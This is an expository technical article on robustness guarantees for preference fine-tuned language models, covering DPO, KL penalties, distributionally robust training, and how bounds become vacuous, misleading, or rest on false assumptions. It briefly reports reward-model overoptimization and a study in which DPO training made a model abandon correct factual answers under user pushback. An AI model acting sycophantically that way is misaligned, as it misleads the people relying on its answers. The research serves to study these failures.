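# When robustness guarantees for fine-tuned language models hold, and when their assumptions fail

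## What a robustness guarantee for a fine-tuned model says

A robustness guarantee for a fine-tuned language model is a theorem about how good, or how safe, the model will be when conditions differ from those its training assumed. Users may have different preferences from the people who judged the training examples, the learned scoring model used in place of human judgement may be inaccurate, or the sample may be small. Researchers prove such theorems about training methods, typically showing that if the data meet certain conditions, the trained model will, with high probability, reach at least a given quality or stay below a given level of harm. How useful the guarantee is depends on the details of the training, especially where the data come from and what the method maximizes.

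### Fine-tuning on preferences

Developers turn a language model from a predictor of text into an assistant by training it further. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns which answers people like better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code. Preference fine-tuning has the least reliable signal of the three because no program can check whether an answer is tactful. Developers instead train the model against a learned substitute for human opinion, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective".

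Each example in the preference data consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better one. Theorists call the language model a policy, a rule that gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the policy before preference training. In the standard account, it also generates the responses that the labellers compare.

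A label records only which response won. To get from wins to scores, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change them, and the comparisons can't determine where zero lies. The reward model $r$ is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Developers fit it by choosing the parameters that make the observed choices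 most probable. They fit a cost model for harm in the same way, using labels that mark the more harmful response.

The next step trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

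The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. When a policy drifts away from those responses, their true quality can fall while the reward model's score keeps rising, a failure called overoptimization.

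This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, some rearranging turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_r$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Suppose the reference gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a careful answer 10%, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$ the careful answer rises to 45%, and with $\beta=0.1$ to 99.96%. The exponential does the same to mistakes. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward model that overrates one response by 0.2 multiplies the odds of that response by more than seven.

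Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut through this scheme. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry formula the rewards of two responses to the same prompt get subtracted, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss written in the policy's own probabilities:

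$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. Developers can minimize this directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The assumptions stay, though. DPO still takes the labels to follow Bradley–Terry, and the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues give still has the reference policy write the responses. They do allow for public datasets whose author model is unavailable. In that case they first train a stand-in reference on the preferred responses, which by their account reduces the mismatch; they do not say that it removes it.

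### The parts of a guarantee

Most guarantees for models trained in these ways fit one template. Let $D$ be the training data, $\hat\pi_D$ the policy that the method produces from them, and $V_u(\hat\pi_D)$ the value of that policy in situation $u$. Then

$$\Pr_D\Big[\,V_u(\hat\pi_D)\ge v\;\text{ for every }u\in U\,\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

This form of guarantee predates chat assistants. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes reinforcement learning algorithms for digital marketing that keep expected performance above a constant with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses both the constant and $\delta$. It calls algorithms of this family Seldonian. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models. They reverse the inequality so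 that it limits harm, and their procedure returns "No Solution Found" when a trained model fails its final test.

The certified quantity, $V$, needs the closest reading, because theorems described as "robust" bound quite different things. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bounds the regret, $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, where $J$ is a policy's average true reward and $\pi^*$ is any comparison policy. Regret suits preference data well because the unknown zero point of the scores cancels in the difference. Chittepu and colleagues bound the average score that a learned cost model gives to the trained policy's responses. This score is an indirect measure of harm as people would judge it, and the Bradley–Terry loss alone does not fix which score means "harmless". The two main theorems in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference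 Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) bound the distance between the parameter vector learned from $n$ examples and the one that unlimited data would give, and neither theorem includes a reward or a measure of harm.

The set $U$ contains the situations the guarantee covers. It can be an ambiguity set, which includes all distributions within a chosen distance of the one that produced the training data. Xu and colleagues train for the worst case over such a set. $U$ can also contain a single distribution, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), whose bounds hold when prompts in use follow the same distribution as in training. These bounds account for the error from training on a finite sample, but they don't cover a change of users unless someone collects labelled data from the new setting. Even a large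 $U$ leaves out some situations. Dong (2026) describes this limit of robust DPO in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*: "robustness to represented shifts is not universal alignment".

Every guarantee also rests on assumptions about the data. The usual ones are that the examples are independent draws, that labels follow Bradley–Terry, and that the data have enough coverage, meaning that they represent the responses the policy in question would generate. Huang and colleagues need coverage only for the policy they compare with, which improves on earlier theorems that needed it for every policy the training might reach. They also assume that the class of policies contains the ideal one and that the rewards implied by the policies have a bounded range. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove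 that enough prompts let training recover the true reward parameters exactly. They acknowledge that the coverage this requires is often missing in practice, and go on to give a weaker result. Both results assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that the learner can observe it.

The algorithm in a theorem may also differ from the program that was run. The theorems of Xu and colleagues concern exact minimizers of a worst-case loss, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features up to a normalizing constant. Nobody can compute that minimizer for a large network, so the experiments, on Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, use two approximations. One penalizes the gradient of the loss, and the other gives extra weight to high-loss examples. Both mostly did better than plain DPO, but this evidence is empirical, and the theorem adds little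 to it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem because their bound depends on the final model and on how compactly its difference from the base model can be described, regardless of the procedure that found it.

The last part of the guarantee is the confidence level, $1-\delta$. If one repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh data, the stated bound would fail in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions. A 95% confidence level does not mean that 95% of conversations will go well. Confidence is also the easiest part to improve. In most of these bounds the margin of error grows with $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, so going from 95% to 99.9% widens it by only about half. A reader can therefore infer very little about the rest of the guarantee from a high confidence level. Sometimes the level is only approximate. Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t-test, which is exact only when the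 average score is normally distributed. They argue that this assumption is reasonable for large samples, and they offer Hoeffding's inequality, which does not require it, as an alternative.

### Vacuous, misleading, and resting on a false assumption

A guarantee is vacuous when it is true but adds no information. For example, if a reward always lies between 0 and 1, a theorem that bounds the error of the estimated reward by 1.4 rules nothing out, because no error could exceed 1 anyway. Bounds for large networks easily become vacuous because they tend to grow with the number of adjustable parameters.

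The main bound in Zhu and colleagues shows how the arithmetic goes. It takes the measured accuracy and subtracts a penalty of

$$\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training prompts, $n$ the number of sampled answers per prompt, and $C$ the number of bits it takes to write down the change that training made to the model. Their mathematics dataset has 456,285 problems, and they sample 64 answers to each problem they score. With those numbers and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty passes 1 once the change takes more than about 130 kilobytes to store, and from there on the bound on accuracy is negative. An adapter (a small set of added weights) of the ordinary kind is far larger than that, and the authors report that a standard one on their 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds at every level of compression they tried.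 A change of 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, costs only about 8 percentage points. By squeezing the update to very small sizes they got bounds within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy of the compressed models. They also hold "non-vacuous" to a stricter standard than being above zero: the bound has to beat both random guessing and the untrained base model. That is a sensible standard, since a certificate that fine-tuning left the model no worse than a coin toss would interest nobody.

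A guarantee is misleading when it is a true theorem about a different quantity from the one the reader has in mind. Suppose a company certifies that the average harm of its assistant's answers is at most 0.01, on a scale where 0 is a harmless answer and 1 is a dangerous one. One prompt in a hundred asks about combining medicines, and the assistant answers all of those dangerously and all other prompts harmlessly. The certificate is correct, because the average harm is 0.01. A hospital that reads it as a promise about its own patients is mistaken, though the company's wording may well have contributed to the mistake.

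*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves a version of this for fine-tuning. It measures, for each prompt, how much probability a desired safe answer loses when training moves the model away from the reference. Even when the mean loss is small, the model can get worse on a nontrivial share of safety prompts. For example, a gain of 0.1 on nine prompts out of ten offsets a loss of 0.9 on the tenth. The paper proposes requiring the loss to stay below a threshold on most individual prompts, which changes the certified quantity but not the rest of the template.

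The third failure is a guarantee that rests on a false assumption. Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 conversations, each scored between 0 and 1. If the conversations are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 0.012 below the measured one. But if the test set consists of 100 paraphrases of each of 100 human-written conversations, and paraphrases of the same conversation all get the same score, the test contains only 100 independent observations and the correct margin is 0.12. The formula still gives 0.012 because it uses only the total number of conversations and the confidence level.

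A false assumption is harder to detect than the other failures. A reader can catch a vacuous bound by comparing it with the range of the reward, and a misleading one by looking up the definition of the quantity it bounds. Neither check reveals a false assumption, because the bound depends only on the sample size, $\delta$ and a few constants, and is the same whether or not the assumption holds. Training doesn't reveal the problem either, since the optimizer lowers its loss on whatever data it gets, and a held-out portion of the same data has the same defect. The model may still be fine when the assumption is false, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

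*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar case in a real pipeline, although it does not test a guarantee. The pipeline is that of OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers used DPO. For nearly half of the preference pairs, the reference policy wrote neither response and nobody compared the two. In these pairs, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one. When the user pushed back on a correct factual answer, the trained model gave it up 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

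The data looked harmless, since only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, only 11 had a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. Training on the two-model pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

Checking how well the preference model fits would not have exposed the problem. If the larger model writes every winning response and the smaller model every losing one, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The hidden score for a response is then the logarithm of the larger model's probability of writing it divided by the smaller model's. This score measures resemblance to the larger model, so the assumption that it measures what people want failed. In the paper's test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller.

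## Ambiguity sets that reweight the training data

Many of the shifts that a guarantee should cover are changes of proportion. For example, questions about medicines may be far more common among a hospital's patients than in the training prompts. An ambiguity set for this kind of shift contains the distributions formed by reweighting the outcomes of the nominal distribution $P$, up to a limit. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains the model to minimize its average loss on whichever distribution in the set makes that loss highest.

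### Three balls and one rare failure

An f-divergence sets the limit by comparing the probabilities $Q(z)$ and $P(z)$ for each outcome $z$. It averages a convex function $f$ of their ratio, with $f(1)=0$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_z P(z)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right).$$

Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence, $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives chi-squared (some papers omit the factor of $\tfrac12$), and $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation, which equals $\tfrac12\sum_z|Q(z)-P(z)|$. The ball of radius $\rho$ is the set of all $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$.

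Suppose an assistant fails on one nominal prompt in 10,000, so $p=0.0001$. The cheapest way to raise the failure probability to $q$ is to scale up all failing prompts by one factor and scale down the rest by another. The KL divergence is then $q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, which reaches 0.1 at $q\approx 2.3\%$. The same calculation for the other two balls gives:

| Ball of radius 0.1 | Nominal probability 1 in 10,000 rises to | Nominal probability zero rises to |
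|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.3% | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.46% | 0 |
| Total variation | 10.01% | 10% |

The three radii are on different scales, so the middle column doesn't rank the balls. The last column shows a difference that no choice of radius removes. If $P(z)=0$ and $Q(z)>0$, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, so a failure with nominal probability zero stays at zero however large the ball is. Total variation depends only on differences in probability, so its ball allows a tenth of the probability to move to an outcome with nominal probability zero.

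In practice, developers don't know $P$ and have only a sample from it. A KL or chi-squared ball centred on the sample gives probability zero to everything outside the sample. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If the sample misses it, the worst-case rate of that failure over the ball is zero, which is below the true rate even before any shift, so the ball gives no guarantee about that failure. The ball also excludes $P$, because $P$ gives some probability to prompts that aren't in the sample. Xu and colleagues instead centre the ball on $P$ and bound the sampling error separately, but failures with zero probability under $P$ still have zero probability everywhere in the ball.

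A total variation ball can include distributions that produce conversations absent from the training data. But new conversations almost never repeat a training conversation word for word, so the total variation distance between a sample of conversations and its source is close to 1, the maximum, and a ball around the sample that includes the source includes nearly every other distribution too. A ball of radius $\rho$ around the source distribution $P$ does give a usable bound. If harm lies between 0 and 1, average harm under any $Q$ in the ball is at most $\rho$ above average harm under $P$. For example, if average harm under $P$ is 0.01 and the radius is 0.1, the limit is 0.11. This limit holds even for failures nobody has seen, because the bound assigns the maximum harm to the tenth of the probability that has moved.

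### Exponential weights

For a KL ball around $n$ training examples, the worst case has a simple form. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ and $w_i$ its new weight. The problem is to maximize $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ subject to $\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)\le\rho$ and $\sum_i w_i=1$. Introduce a multiplier $\tau$ for the first constraint and $\mu$ for the second, and set the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero:

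$$\ell_i-\tau\big(\log(n w_i)+1\big)-\mu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

The remaining task is to find the $\tau$ at which the divergence equals $\rho$. The formula is the same as the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the training sample in place of the reference policy and the loss in place of the reward. If one example in 10,000 has loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to $\tau\approx0.18$. The bad example then gets about 230 times the weight of any other, or 2.3% of the total weight, as shown in the table.

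KLDPO, the KL version of robust DPO by Xu and colleagues, uses these weights directly. Each training step computes the DPO loss $\ell_i$ of every pair, forms weights proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The method also subtracts the mean loss before forming the weights, but this has no effect once they are normalized. KLDPO adds very little computation to DPO.

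The theorem about KLDPO fixes the radius, but the algorithm fixes $\tau$ instead, so the radius changes whenever the losses do. Suppose seven pairs have a loss of 0.3 and an eighth has a loss of 2. At $\tau=1$, the eighth pair gets 44% of the weight, and the weights have a KL divergence of 0.30 from uniform. Later in training, when the losses have fallen to 0.05 and 0.25, the same $\tau$ gives the eighth pair 15% of the weight, and the divergence is 0.002. A reader would need the divergence at each step to know which shifts the training covered.

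Very small values of $\tau$ have the opposite problem, because the update then depends almost entirely on the hardest pair. Xu and colleagues use values from 0.1 down to 0.005 in their language-model experiments. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times as much weight. Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the pairs carry information about all directions of the parameter space under every distribution in the ball. A single pair carries information about only one direction, so concentrating the weight on one pair breaks this assumption.

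### Total variation in practice

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation balls for the reward model, for reinforcement learning against it, and for DPO. At each step, a solver finds the weights that give the highest loss on the current batch while staying within distance $\rho$ of uniform. This moves $\rho$ of the total weight from the lowest-loss examples to the one with the highest loss. In a batch of 16 with $\rho=0.4$, the highest-loss example gets 46% of the weight and the six lowest-loss examples get none. At $\rho=1$, the distance limit has no effect, so the step uses only the highest-loss example.

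Because the weights stay on examples in the batch, the algorithm can't prepare the model for unseen failures, although the total variation ball would include them. The mismatch also affects the theory. The convergence proofs for the reward model and for DPO rest on a lemma about losses of size at most $B$. It puts the average gap between the worst case within a batch of $n$ examples and the worst case over the whole ball at no more than

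$$3B(1+2\rho)\sqrt{\frac{4+\log n}{n}}.$$

This lemma can't be right as stated in the March 2025 version. Suppose the loss is 1 on one example in a billion and 0 on all others, with $\rho=0.1$. The ball contains a distribution with an average loss of 0.1. A batch of a million examples has about one chance in a thousand of including the bad example, so the worst case within the batch is almost always 0. The gap is therefore about 0.1, while the formula's bound is 0.015. Mandal and colleagues credit a similar bound for chi-squared to earlier work. The example doesn't contradict that bound, because a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event only to about 0.0014%.

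The experiments can still be informative without the theorem. The authors trained reward models from Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on 400,000 preference pairs. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The code column below shows the average over the benchmark's six programming subsets.

| Training | Overall | Safety | Mathematics subset | Code subsets |
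|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.8 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 82.8 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 72.9 | 80.8 | 55.5 | 81.3 |
| $\rho=0.2$ | 73.3 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 83.9 |
| $\rho=0.4$ | 74.7 | 80.4 | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| $\rho=0.6$ | 71.9 | 79.3 | 55.3 | 82.7 |
| $\rho=0.8$ | 73.3 | 76.6 | 66.2 | 82.5 |
| $\rho=1.0$ | 73.4 | 79.3 | 70.9 | 81.8 |

Almost all of the overall gain at $\rho=0.4$ comes from one mathematics subset. Safety doesn't improve by more than 0.3 points at any radius, and it falls by four at $\rho=0.8$. The gain also depends on the training data. Without the training pairs from Chatbot Arena conversations, standard training scored 72.5, while robust training scored 73.0 at $\rho=0.1$ and 51.8 at $\rho=0.6$. With a different source left out and a chi-squared ball, standard training scored 73.0, while robust training scored 74.5 at $\rho=0.2$ and 56.5 at $\rho=0.4$. Choosing the radius from a guess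 about future users could easily produce a much worse model.

The DPO results look better. At $\rho=0.8$, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.2% on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and from 69.0% to 70.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, though the second figure dropped to 56.5% at $\rho=1$. But accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution also rose, from 60.9% to 65.6%. Training for the worst case should lower accuracy on the training distribution if the ordinary method has already reached its best accuracy there. A gain of nearly five points suggests that DPO was undertrained after its single epoch and that extra weight on hard pairs sped up learning. Faster learning is useful, but it isn't evidence of robustness to a shift.

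Robust reinforcement learning, using PPO (proximal policy optimization) on 5,000 prompts, raised the RewardBench average from 48.7 to 52.3 at $\rho=0.1$, again mostly because of gains on the mathematics subset. Each robust PPO run also used the robust reward model with the same radius, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

### When the model fits every example

Reweighting can also leave the result of training almost unchanged. Researchers found this with image and text classifiers years before anyone applied DRO to preference data.

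Part of the explanation applies to models of any size. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied f-divergence balls when the loss counts errors. Every error then has loss 1 and every correct answer loss 0, so the worst case can only shift weight from correct answers to errors. For a given ball, the worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the original error rate. In a KL ball of radius 0.1, a 1% error rate becomes 8.1% and a 2% rate becomes 10.9%. The model with the lower original rate also has the lower worst-case rate, unless both worst-case rates reach 100%. The same holds for any yes-or-no measure of harm, so a developer who selects the model with the lowest worst-case harm rate over such a ball selects the one with the lowest ordinary harm rate.

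Training uses smoother losses, for which the weights do matter. Hu and colleagues proved that robust training with these losses matches ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, measuring error under the worst change in class proportions. Reweighting individual examples gave a higher error than ordinary training on five of the eight. They got better results by sorting the examples into groups in advance and giving all examples in a group the same weight. On a dataset of census records, this cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

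Reweighting can also fail because large networks can fit every training example. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares ordinary training with training for the worst of several known groups. On a task of recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare, both methods reached essentially perfect training accuracy in every group, so there was no loss left to reweight. Both got 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. On a language task, ordinary training scored 65.7% and robust training 66.4%. Robust training helped noticeably only on a third task, telling waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds, where it scored 76.9% against 60.0% for ordinary training.

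Stopping training early, before the network fitted every example, raised worst-group accuracy under robust training to 88.3% on the celebrity images, 86.0% on the bird images and 77.7% on the language task. Average accuracy fell by only a few points. A penalty on large parameters, thousands of times stronger than usual, worked about as well on the two image tasks but didn't help on the language task. Under ordinary training, neither change fixed the low accuracy on rare groups, because the network fitted the common groups at their expense when it could no longer fit every example. Regularization made the group weights matter again under robust training by forcing a trade-off in accuracy between groups.

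Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain the failure mathematically in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, every gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters only move within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the examples. The weights affect the path and speed of training, but any reweighting method that drives the training error to zero arrives at that point.

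DPO has a logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. Zhai and colleagues show that in linear models, the direction of the parameters still converges to the same limit however the training examples are weighted, provided that no example's weight shrinks to zero. A penalty on the parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to visibly worsen the fit to the training data. These results assume long training, and Zhai and colleagues extend parts of them to very wide networks.

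For the log-linear policies in the KLDPO theorem, DPO is exactly a linear model with logistic loss. Xu and colleagues bound the size of the parameter vector, which keeps training away from the limit that Zhai and colleagues describe. Language-model training usually has no such bound. The $\beta$ in the DPO loss doesn't replace it, because $\beta$ only rescales the margin (the number inside $\sigma$), and a larger margin always lowers the loss on a pair with a definite label.

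Whether preference training of large models behaves like this is still an open question. The robust methods mostly train for one to four epochs, which amounts to early stopping, so their gains are consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' findings. In Xu and colleagues' leaderboard experiment, plain DPO ran for two, four and six epochs, while the robust versions stopped after two. They label the six-epoch run overfit. A decisive test would train plain DPO and the robust versions to near-zero loss and compare them on a shifted population. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Mandal and colleagues report such a test.

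### Mislabelled pairs

Giving more weight to high-loss pairs makes sense if a high loss marks a kind of user whose preferences the model fits poorly, but it can also mark a wrong label. Suppose 10% of the pairs have their labels swapped, and the model has learned the correct preference with a margin of 2 on every pair. The loss on a swapped pair is then exactly 2 higher than on a correct one. With $\tau=1$, exponential weights give each swapped pair $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of a correct one, so the mislabeled 10% of the data gets 45% of the total weight.

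Wrong labels do damage even without the extra weight. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and swapped some of the labels at random. Swapping 10% or 30% slowed training and lowered the reward it reached, and with 40% swapped, a smaller $\beta$ didn't make up the loss. Their remedy, Dr. DPO, minimizes

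$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\exp(-\ell_i/\beta')\Big),$$

where $\beta'$ has the role of $\tau$. The gradient of this expression weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(-\ell_i/\beta')$. The sign is the reverse of KLDPO's, and in the example above the swapped pairs get 1.5% of the weight instead of 45%.

Dr. DPO's objective uses the distribution in the KL ball under which the labels are *most* likely, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimizing against the worst case. Its loss is never higher than the ordinary average loss, so a small value doesn't guarantee good performance even on average, let alone after a shift. Two methods with "distributionally robust" in their names thus change the weights in opposite directions. Because the loss alone can't distinguish a careless label from a minority's sincere preference, a method that protects against careless labels will tend to neglect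 minority preferences.

Extra information about the labels offers a way out. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that each pair comes with an estimate $q$ of the probability that the first response is better, for example from several annotators' votes. Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves prompts and responses alone and puts a chi-squared ball (without the half) around each $q$:

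$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho .$$

The loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case lies at an end of this interval. The worst case is $\hat p=\max\{0,\,q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}$ if the policy currently favours the first response, and $\hat p=\min\{1,\,q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}$ if it favours the second. Training therefore needs no inner optimization or approximation. When $\hat p$ is not clipped at 0 or 1, the robust loss equals the DPO loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ times the absolute margin. The added term penalizes confident preferences where the labels are uncertain.

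With $\rho=0.1$ and $q=0.7$, a policy that favours the first response trains as if the probability were 0.56. At $q=0.99$, the probability shifts only to 0.96. At $q=1$, it does not shift at any radius, because the zero-probability limit applies here too. DPO-PRO is therefore the same as plain DPO on ordinary one-vote data unless someone softens the labels first. If the interval contains one half, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns no preference from that pair. At $\rho=0.1$, this happens for every $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65.

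That last fact matters for the main experiment, in which Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They treated a reward model's preferences as the truth and flipped them with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that the reward model scored above the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | No flips | 0.3 | 0.6 |
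|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

According to the text, DPO-PRO has the best reward-model scores at every noise level, but at 0.3 both older methods score higher. At 0.6, more labels are flipped than correct, and every $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With $\rho=0.1$, the robust loss on every pair is then smallest when the policy has the same preference between the two responses as the reference policy. So DPO-PRO's lead at 0.6 probably comes from learning less from labels that are mostly wrong. The results don't include the untrained reference policy, which would be the natural comparison.

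In a second experiment, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote reward functions for a scheduling problem from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that decides each week which mothers should get a call from a health worker. A language model judged each pair of candidate functions ten times, and the votes gave $q$. With clean labels, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the functions in the training data, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With labels flipped at a rate of 0.3, the order reversed, with DPO at 45.0%, Dr. DPO at 54.8% and DPO-PRO at 63.9%. DPO-PRO therefore did 29 points better with noisy labels than with clean ones. Robustness to noise could explain a smaller decline than DPO's, but not an improvement, so the result is weak evidence for the method until someone repeats the runs.

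## Ambiguity sets that move the training data

A hospital's patients will ask some questions that don't occur in the training data, though many of them will resemble questions that do. KL and chi-squared balls around the data exclude such questions, and a total variation ball treats a close paraphrase of a training question the same as a string of random letters. A Wasserstein distance accounts for resemblance by using a distance between single examples, called the ground metric, to measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

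### The cost of moving probability

Write $d(z,z')$ for the ground metric. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much probability moves from each example $z$ to each example $z'$. The first-order Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan that starts from $P$ and ends at $Q$:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')\big].$$

Moving a tenth of the probability by 0.5 counts as 0.05, and so does moving all of it by 0.05. If no example resembles any other, so that any two different examples are at distance 1, the total is the share of probability that moves. This special case is the total variation distance.

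Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball looks hopeless, because it means searching over all distributions of texts. A dual formula reduces the search to one unknown number, $\eta$, which acts as a price per unit of distance:

$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\eta\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\eta\,d(z,z')\big]\Big\}.$$

For each training example, the inner part finds the replacement example that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for moving to it. Any value of $\eta$ gives an upper limit on the worst case, and the value that gives the lowest limit makes it equal to the worst case.

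Suppose now that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Setting $\eta=L$ means that no move raises the loss by more than it costs, so the inner part is just $\ell(z)$, and

$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+L\rho .$$

If average harm is 0.01 and the radius is 0.1, then $L=0.5$ limits the worst case to 0.06. With $L=5$ the limit is 0.51, and with $L=10$ it is 1.01, which is vacuous if harm lies between 0 and 1. The bound covers failures that don't appear in the training data, but using it requires knowing $L$.

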